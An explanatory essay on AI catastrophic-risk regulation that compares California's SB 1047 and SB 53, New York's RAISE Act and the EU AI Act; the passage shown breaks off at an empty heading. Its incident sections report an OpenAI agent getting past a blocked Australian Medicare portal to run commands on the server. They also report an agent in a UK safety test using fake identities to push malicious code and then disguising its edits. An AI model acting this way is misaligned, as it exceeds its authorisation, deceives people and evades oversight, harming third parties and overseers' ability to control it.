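# Catastrophic-risk arguments for regulating AI now: power-grid failure, financial disruption and weapons of mass harm

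## Where the three scenarios come from and what the law counts as catastrophic

The catastrophic-risk argument for AI regulation is that governments should put legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI systems before one of those systems contributes to a disaster. Its supporters usually illustrate it with three scenarios: AI helps to shut down a power grid, disrupts the financial system, or makes biological and chemical weapons easier to build. Some critics regard all three as speculation that draws attention away from harms already recorded in court cases, official figures or studies, such as sexual deepfakes and biased hiring tools. Other critics take the dangers seriously but would rather regulate what people do with AI, or strengthen the grids and banks that an attacker might target.

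The argument had its first major legislative test in a 2024 California bill. The bill failed, but later laws adopted many of its terms, and the debate over it established disagreements that continue today.

### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final text would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause "critical harm", keep the means to shut them down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI rules.

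Two of the three scenarios were in the public debate by July 2024. *California is eyeing legislation that would make AI firms ensure their systems* (Nguyễn, 2024), an Associated Press report, described a bill meant to stop people from manipulating AI systems to wipe out the state's electric grid or help build chemical weapons. Experts in the report thought such things possible in the future. Wiener told a hearing that the bill concerned models that "do not exist today but will exist in the near future". Meta and Google opposed it and wanted the rules to fall on people who exploit AI systems for harm. On the day legislators were due to vote on the bill, they were also considering a separate measure against discrimination by AI tools that screen job and rental applications.

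Both chambers passed SB 1047 by wide margins in late August. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it, but eight California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of where people deploy them.

All three scenarios appear in a statement by Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, which Senator Scott Wiener's office collected with other reactions in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Gandhi warned that AI systems without safeguards might soon do catastrophic damage, for example by "disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid, or creating biological weapons".

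In the same press release, Wiener's staff used a different list, describing the bill as protection against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, against chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and against "automated crime". (Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as electricity, water, payments and hospitals.) The list changed again in 2025, when California's legislators wrote the successor law, SB 53. Its findings, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control in ways they cannot readily stop. All of these lists include hacking and weapons, but only Gandhi's includes a financial crisis, which the legal definitions also omit.

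### What a frontier model is

In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models that fit this description change as the technology improves, so legislators needed something they could measure, and they chose the amount of computation used in training. A developer trains a model by running enormous quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time. The total number of additions and multiplications this takes is a rough measure of the size of the training effort, and larger efforts have tended to produce more capable models.

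California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, which would take a supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second more than three years. The threshold applies to "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for many different tasks, and the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. A company that crosses the threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. SB 1047 had used the same 10²⁶ figure but paired it with a training cost of more than $100 million. As of July 2024, no model had cost that much to train. Developers have since released models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

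Legislators left other developers out because, according to the findings in SB 53, they wanted early warning of serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Computing power is also a practical legal test, because a developer can work out before training starts whether the law will apply, and outsiders have some chance of checking. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, weighing both of these points.

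The test is crude, though, because it measures what went into a model rather than how dangerous the model is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would fall under the threshold, even though a US government testing centre had found them far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safety rules, than comparable American ones. Better training methods could also give models below the threshold dangerous abilities. The legislators acknowledged this limitation in the findings, writing that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might then call for further legislation.

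### Four legal definitions

The laws use different terms for the kind of harm they cover. The table compares a late version of SB 1047, from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), with SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as amended in 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

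| Law | Term | How large the harm must be | How the harm must come about | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "Critical harm" | "Mass casualties" (no number given) or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | A CBRN weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; a crime by a model under "limited human oversight"; other grave harms of "comparable severity" | Vetoed in 2024 |
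| California SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | "Expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model with "no meaningful human oversight"; a model evading control | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | "Catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
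| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk" | No figure; a "significant impact on the Union market" | The reach of the most capable general-purpose models, or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Applies to new models since August 2025 |

The two American laws that survived, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are nearly identical. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's. She signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches SB 53's almost word for word. The New York law does not yet bind anyone, but EconoTimes' *New York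 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that large developers could already register with the state and had to do so by January 1.

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states, including Illinois, with frontier AI laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, sees the state laws and bills as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The federal bills of 2026 are still proposals.

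SB 53 is a much lighter law than the one Newsom rejected. A large developer must publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the state sets no standard for the plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the approach "very light-touch". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Some duties apply well below the catastrophic threshold. Frontier developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. An incident can qualify if a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured. It can also qualify without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The 50-person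 threshold therefore mostly governs what companies must plan for and assess, rather than what they must report.

In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. In finance, the same term means the risk that trouble at some firms or services stops the whole system from working. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Its concept of systemic risk is broader than the American ones. The recitals (the Act's explanatory preamble) mention disruption of critical sectors and CBRN weapons, as well as harmful bias and disinformation, which SB 53 leaves out. A European regulator can therefore put algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unfair differences in how an automated system treats people by race, sex, age or a similar trait, in the same category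 as a blackout. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds legal uncertainty about the scope of that duty.

### How the three scenarios fit the categories

Of the three scenarios, weapons of mass harm best fit the legal definition of catastrophic risk. All the American texts name them, and SB 53 and RAISE count a model's "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing one. Information does not count if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a chatbot that repeats a passage from a toxicology textbook creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The legislators were concerned with uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had, such as a search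 engine. This idea was more explicit in the March 2024 version of SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) summarised that draft as covering harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to such a model. The statute leaves open whether AI gives that kind of help, which is a question for experiments.

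SB 1047 clearly covered attacks on the power grid. A grid is critical infrastructure on any definition, and the bill covered both a model that conducts a cyberattack and a model that gives someone "precise instructions" for one. SB 53 covers a cyberattack on any target, but only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose hackers use a frontier model to find weaknesses in a utility's network, choose the targets themselves and black out a city. SB 1047 would probably have counted that as critical harm, but on a plain reading of SB 53 it is not a catastrophic risk, because people were in charge throughout.

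The statute does not define "meaningful" oversight, so it is unclear how much human steering is enough. An AI agent that works alone for a day after a single instruction might or might not be under meaningful oversight. The type of loss matters too. Deaths, serious injuries and wrecked equipment in a blackout all count, but a large share of an outage's cost is lost business, which a court might well refuse to call damage to property.

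The financial system fits worst of all. None of the American laws names a financial crisis, so the scenario has to come in under some other heading, and what happens then depends on how the crisis starts:

- *A model breaks into a payment network on its own and steals or destroys more than $1 billion.* This counts under SB 53, as a cyberattack or as theft. "Property" there includes intangible property.
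- *Criminals direct a model to do the same thing.* This runs into the oversight condition, exactly as the hackers at the utility do.
- *Trading systems at many firms react to the same signal and sell together, and markets crash.* This almost certainly falls outside. Nobody has attacked anything, and SB 53's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) does not include trading badly.

The second reason the crash would not count is that section 22757.16 of SB 53 does not treat a "loss of value of equity", meaning ownership shares, as damage to or loss of property. If an AI-driven panic wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold. Section 1423 of New York's RAISE Act contains the same rule.

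The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the equity exemption among several changes to SB 53 meant to meet opponents' concerns. An earlier 2025 draft, as the committee described it, set the limits at more than 100 people or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", which could plausibly have covered a wide range of financial losses. By September the drafters had lowered the first limit to more than 50 people, dropped the reference to money and added the exemption. It is unclear from the texts whether losses on bonds or bank deposits count. Those are not equity, but a fall in the price of a bond is not obviously "damage" to it.

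SB 1047 would have left more room to count financial disruption as catastrophic. It defined critical infrastructure to include systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on "economic security", which describes a payment network well, and its clause on other harms of comparable severity might have covered some other financial harms. The recitals of the EU AI Act also mention economic security, but the code of practice that the European Commission endorsed for these models in 2025 singles out four risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and financial instability is not among them.

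New York's RAISE Act has no category for a financial crisis, even though the office that will administer it sits inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Anyone who cites financial disruption as a reason to pass laws like this one is relying on a scenario that the laws mostly leave out, so the three scenarios don't support the same bill equally. The omission doesn't make financial disruption unlikely, and bank regulators may already have better tools for it.

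### Catastrophic is far short of existential

Public argument about AI often fails to distinguish existential risk from catastrophic risk. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A catastrophic risk, as these statutes use the term, is a risk of harm above a stated size from one event. That size is far smaller than extinction. SB 53 sets a threshold of 50 people and never uses the word "extinction".

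Ordinary disasters show the scale of event that the legislators had in mind. When a twelve-storey block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in June 2021, 98 people died, nearly twice the number in the statute. The Camp Fire, which a utility's power line started in northern California in November 2018, killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings, so it exceeded the statute's thresholds for both casualties and financial damage. The financial threshold, a billion dollars, is about what California's economy produces in a little over two hours. Neither disaster would count as an AI catastrophe, since no model contributed to either.

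SB 53 would make just as much sense to someone who put the chance of human extinction at zero, so a critic who dismisses it because extinction sounds like science fiction has not engaged with it. An advocate likewise cannot use the urgency of preventing extinction to argue for a law whose threshold is harm on the scale of a bad apartment collapse. An expert's estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity is also a poor guide to the chance that AI contributes to 51 serious injuries, which must be at least as high and could be many times higher.

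The threshold is strict in one respect, however, because the harm must arise from a single incident. If swindlers used a frontier model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each, one at a time, the victims would lose $2 billion, twice the statutory figure. But on the natural reading, these would be a million separate incidents, each far below the threshold. The same reading would exclude the harm from sexual deepfakes and from hiring software that rejects qualified applicants year after year, however large the total. The law firm memo Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as being about catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

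## The case for regulating before a catastrophe happens

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the decision an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Advocates of early regulation need not claim that a disaster is certain, or even likely. They argue that governments are accepting a risk they could reduce at a bearable price. The reactions to the veto that Senator Scott Wiener's office published, and later statements by researchers and legislators, point to an argument with four premises:

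1. An AI-assisted disaster could be very large, and some of the damage would be permanent.
2. Legislatures take years to act, while AI capabilities change in months.
3. A developer would bear only part of the cost of a disaster, and might be unable to pay even that.
4. Nobody can enforce a developer's voluntary promises.

Few advocates lay the argument out this formally, and the point about inability to pay comes more from the economics of liability than from their speeches. The premises give reasons to think that waiting is dangerous and that companies won't solve the problem alone, but they aren't enough to justify any particular law. Whether a rule is worth having also depends on its cost and on how much danger it removes.

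### A disaster might be impossible to undo

Calvin warned that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly", and Wiener wanted safeguards "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs". Legislators usually wait until they see a harm, then pass a rule and let the courts compensate the victims. That approach works tolerably well for small, frequent harms but badly if the first case kills thousands of people.

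The three scenarios differ in how reversible they are. Engineers can restore power and a central bank can lend to failing banks, but neither can bring back people who died in a blackout or years of work lost in a slump. An engineered disease that spreads from person to person is much harder to stop once released. So is a model whose developer has published its weights, because anyone who downloaded a copy can keep it even if a later law forbids it. The premise of irreversibility is therefore strongest for biological weapons and weakest for finance.

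### Legislatures are slower than developers

Geoffrey Hinton, supporting SB 1047, said that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, "would have predicted how far AI would progress". Lawmaking has moved more slowly than AI. Almost two years passed between SB 1047's introduction and the day its much lighter successor took effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later.

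Even specialists can fall behind as AI advances. In one 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave the models access to the open internet, a risk its staff had accepted with earlier, weaker systems. AISI admitted in its *Incident Report* that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

Rapid change is also a problem for early legislation. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, since ChatGPT's release was still 19 months away, and negotiators had to add them later. Detailed technical requirements written today may be out of date by the time they take effect. Rapid change is therefore a better argument for giving an agency information and adaptable powers than for fixing the details in a statute.

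### Developers would not pay the full cost

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice feared that young people would inherit "a world bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way". Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the transaction. A developer earns money from each model it releases, but strangers would suffer most of the damage if someone used one to make a weapon.

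Courts can correct this by making a company pay for the harm it causes, but no company can pay more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility whose power line started the Camp Fire, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because it faced an estimated $30 billion in claims from that fire and earlier ones. It later settled with victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. Investors value the leading AI developers at far more than that utility was ever worth, so some of them could perhaps pay for a disaster of that size. But much of their value is expected future profit, which a disaster might wipe out, and the developer responsible could be a small one. Victims would also have to prove that the model had made a difference, which is hard when a criminal used it to cause the harm.

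Competition adds to the problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, argued that people inside the leading companies see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and he did not think private companies should make such decisions alone. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet took a similar view of the incentives. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* states that because markets reward fast development, regulation "should create equally strong incentives for safety".

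### Nobody can enforce a promise

Wiener credited the large AI companies with "admirable commitments" but objected that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". SB 53 has since made some commitments enforceable, because a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety plan now violates California law.

Voluntary disclosure had a mixed record in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hijacked a German wiki site. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, but OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had done so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did all announce serious failures to contain their agents that summer. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute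 for Law & AI (LawAI) still judged voluntary reports "insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate.

OpenAI said in September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). That fits Coxon's account, since a binding rule would also bind the competitor a company fears. It also fits the suspicion of unnamed critics in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that only dominant companies can comply with.

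### When a rule is worth its cost

A simple test connects the premises to an actual decision. Let *C* be what a rule costs society each year, *L* the loss from a disaster, and Δ*p* the amount by which the rule lowers the yearly probability of that disaster. On average the rule is worth having if

*C* < Δ*p* × *L*

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and a rule would lower its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3% to 0.2%. The rule would reduce expected losses by $100 million a year (0.001 × $100 billion), so it is worth having if it costs less than that. The table shows the break-even cost for other values.

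| Cut in yearly probability | $1 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $1 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.001 percentage points | $10,000 | $1 million | $10 million |

A law's benefit depends on how much it reduces the probability of a disaster and on how large the loss would be. A law that did nothing to prevent a disaster would be worthless, even if the disaster were quite likely. The law's cost includes useful products that arrive late or never, as well as the salaries of compliance staff. For a loss of $1 billion, the financial threshold in SB 53, cutting the annual probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth only $1 million a year, which would pay for a handful of engineers. The case for such a law therefore depends on disasters far larger than the smallest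 one it covers.

The same arithmetic can be used to measure the gap between a developer's interests and the public's. Suppose a company could pay at most $20 billion in damages. If it considers only its own losses, that 0.1-point cut is worth $20 million to the company, compared with $100 million to society. The company would therefore reject a $50 million safety measure that achieved the cut, even though the benefit to society would be twice the cost.

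### The option to act later

Opponents of early regulation can answer that governments will know more in a few years and can act then. That knowledge would be valuable, but only if governments could still change course. In a 1974 analysis of decisions about developing wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found that the prospect of learning more is an extra reason to avoid irreversible steps.

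Waiting to regulate can make sense when a government will soon learn whether a danger is real. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and a rule would cost $200 million a year. If the danger is real, the rule would prevent $300 million in expected losses a year. If it isn't, the rule would prevent nothing. The average benefit of imposing the rule today is therefore $150 million a year, which is less than its cost, so the government should wait.

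Now suppose the government learns that the danger is real but needs three more years to pass a law and hire people who can enforce it. Each year without the rule loses $100 million in net benefits, so the delay costs $300 million. There was an even chance of ending up in this position, so it would have been worth spending up to $150 million in advance to be ready to act at once. If the disaster happens during the delay, or is how everyone learns that the danger was real, the government can no longer prevent it.

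Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI base a strategy on this reasoning in their essay *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the "institutions, information channels and legal authorities" needed in an emergency. They argue that building these takes years, so society cannot wait until the most powerful systems exist. Their argument assumes a real possibility that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. Someone who rejects that assumption has less reason to hurry, though the strategy favours measures that hinder innovation only a little, and less than most strategies would.

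Supporters of regulation who are asked to wait may also doubt their opponents' assurance that it will come once there is evidence. Under one LawAI proposal, a legislature would pass the law now, but it would take effect only once AI tools can check compliance cheaply, for example at no more than $10,000 per model with error rates of 1% or less. The weakness, acknowledged in the proposal, is that officials who dislike the law could put off declaring that such tools exist.

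### Imagined disasters

Anyone can invent a disaster with enormous losses. If that were enough to justify regulation, the argument for regulating before a catastrophe would justify any precaution, which would be a decisive objection to it.

When the possible loss is finite, a tiny reduction in its probability isn't enough to justify a costly rule. A rule that lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by one in a billion is worth $100 a year. To justify a costly rule, an advocate has to describe how the disaster would happen, show that the rule would interfere with it, and defend a figure for Δ*p*, the reduction in yearly probability. A ban on radio broadcasts to avoid attracting hostile aliens meets none of these requirements, and the loss of radio would be certain.

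The objection has more force when the loss is human extinction. Someone who treats that loss as infinite can use any probability above zero to justify any rule, however burdensome. An opponent can reject the same rule by imagining that it might delay a technology that would have saved humanity from something else, so the calculation gives no guidance. Limiting the argument to losses on the scale of a city or a region avoids this problem, but the case for regulation then depends on ordinary evidence about how those losses could happen.

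The argument is weakest in its evidence, because nobody has measured how much any AI law lowers the chance of any disaster. An advocate might estimate a reduction of 0.1 percentage points and a critic 0.001, a hundredfold difference, and neither would have much data. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, are relevant to how a disaster could happen, but they don't show how much a law would reduce the risk.

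### An agent enters an Australian government server

On June 18, 2026, researchers at OpenAI asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked it repeatedly. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

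According to OpenAI's notification to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model then found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back.

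The direct harm was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. Albanese said he knew of no one affected by the breach and no wider compromise of the agency's network, although investigations were still under way at the time. In November he called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

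The delays alarmed officials more than the damage did. According to Information Age, the agent entered the portal on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review. OpenAI told the government on September 10, in an email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. So OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done for nearly eight weeks, and then knew for about four more without telling the Australian government. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery, modelled on California's, could have shortened only the second delay.

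In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. The Albanese government now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". Reviewers at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet thought the incident's immediate effects mattered less than what it revealed about Australia's preparedness, and they expected more such incidents.

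Advocates can fairly use this as a warning. It also gives their opponents an argument, because a minor incident strengthened a government's case for AI legislation it was already preparing, without a catastrophe. Waiting for warnings is a reasonable policy if small incidents come first, somebody discloses them, and they leave enough time to act. In the Australian case, a small incident did come first, but disclosure took almost twelve weeks.

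### Agents act against real people in a UK test

AISI's incident began as a routine test of hacking ability. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. They left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests because they wanted to measure the most the models could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a sustained attempt by one Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the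 agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left account details and instructions where other agents working on the same challenge could find them, and some of those agents later used them.

The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. The agents did not break out of their test environment, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert.

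It is debatable how far these results apply to ordinary use. The public cannot get these models in the configuration that AISI tested. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the permitted scope, which may have made it more likely to misbehave, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so.

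It is also unclear how well the agent understood its situation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real" but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. When AISI published its report, it called its evidence on this question mixed and was still analysing it.

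Neither incident involved a power grid, a bank or a weapon, or came close to causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But they add evidence that agents will sometimes attack real targets while pursuing an innocuous or simulated task. Both also happened during internal research and testing, before any public release, so a law that applied only when a company put a model on sale would not have covered them.

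### Warnings from inside the companies

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced his resignation on X. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

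Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, which suggests that his warning is sincere rather than marketing, though he could still be wrong. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, NDTV reported, and feared a future superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves. Much of the coverage left out this qualification. His warning therefore supports acting early because lawmaking is slow, but it is weak evidence that today's models could black out a city.

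The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries that week to put "cast-iron guarantees" around AI safety "before it is too late", according to Fortune (2026). Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working with leaders of both parties on a bill about AI's "catastrophic risks". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes proposals including a compulsory "kill switch", a pause on advanced AI and a select committee.

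Many did not share this urgency. One senior Democrat said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave no sign of planning a broad AI bill. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats were already describing AI legislation as something to take up in 2027, if they won a majority.

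## The case for putting documented harms first

Some of SB 1047's opponents wanted AI regulation that targeted different harms. On August 15, 2024, eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". They thought it largely ignored "demonstrable" risks such as disinformation and non-consensual deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio of real people, made or altered with AI. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* identifies Zoe Lofgren as the leader of the group, which also included Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna.

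Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had made the same case to Senator Wiener in a letter on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation but "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties or produced weapons. Her only source for the second claim was an academic paper from February 2024, which provides little evidence about the models of 2026. Her principle that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" doesn't depend on the paper's date. She stated it after the veto, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

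Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) also told the speaker of the California Assembly that tests for dangerous abilities were underdeveloped and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly. They offered to support "a more thoughtful, targeted approach to address real-world harm", and gave scams and non-consensual pornography as examples. California's legislature was already working on some of these harms. A lawyer quoted in Roll Call said Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects including deepfakes.

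### Evidence that already exists

Researchers and civil-rights groups have also made several independent arguments for the same priority. The simplest is that there is already proof of present harms. In March 2024, 21 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumer Reports, wrote to the US commerce secretary about the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. In the letter, CDT's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024), they called the evidence for existential risk "in many ways speculative" and contrasted it with a large body of research on racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil-rights abuses in policing.

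The 21 groups accepted that novel risks deserve "some attention". They argued for starting with present harms because an agency that learns to measure and remedy them will be better prepared for later ones, even for AI "hijacking critical infrastructure systems". This is partly right, since the agency would keep the habit of testing systems before release and following up afterwards. But it would need mostly different tests, because comparing how software scores Black and white applicants doesn't show whether a model could help a terrorist make nerve gas.

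Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender make the argument more sharply in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They see wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as the real threat, and they call much of the research behind extinction warnings "junk science" that nobody outside the companies can reproduce. They also write that language models cannot reason, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agent that found its own way into an Australian government server in June 2026. Their complaint about secrecy holds up better, because outsiders still depend on developers for much of what they know about the most capable models.

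### The people who bear the harm

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its open letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who promptly disowned the campaign. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from the choices of the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants under automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering violent material. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that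 some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, developed this into an argument about power. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argued that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us", and that in many cases those with power apply it to people who cannot opt out or get a mistake corrected. A tenant rejected by screening software, for example, didn't choose the software and gets none of the money it saves the landlord. On this view, the tenant has a claim to protection even if some future disaster would do more damage in total.

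The argument is about justice, and it would still hold if catastrophic risk were shown to be large. But it doesn't settle which harms to address first, because disasters also fall hardest on people with few resources. A long blackout is more dangerous for someone who relies on an oxygen machine at home than for someone who can drive to a hotel.

People who hold this position also disagree about the remedy. Brennan and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether one AI system or another is good, and want to end a few companies' control of the whole industry. Civil-rights groups mostly want enforceable duties for particular decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan.

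### Claims that a court can test

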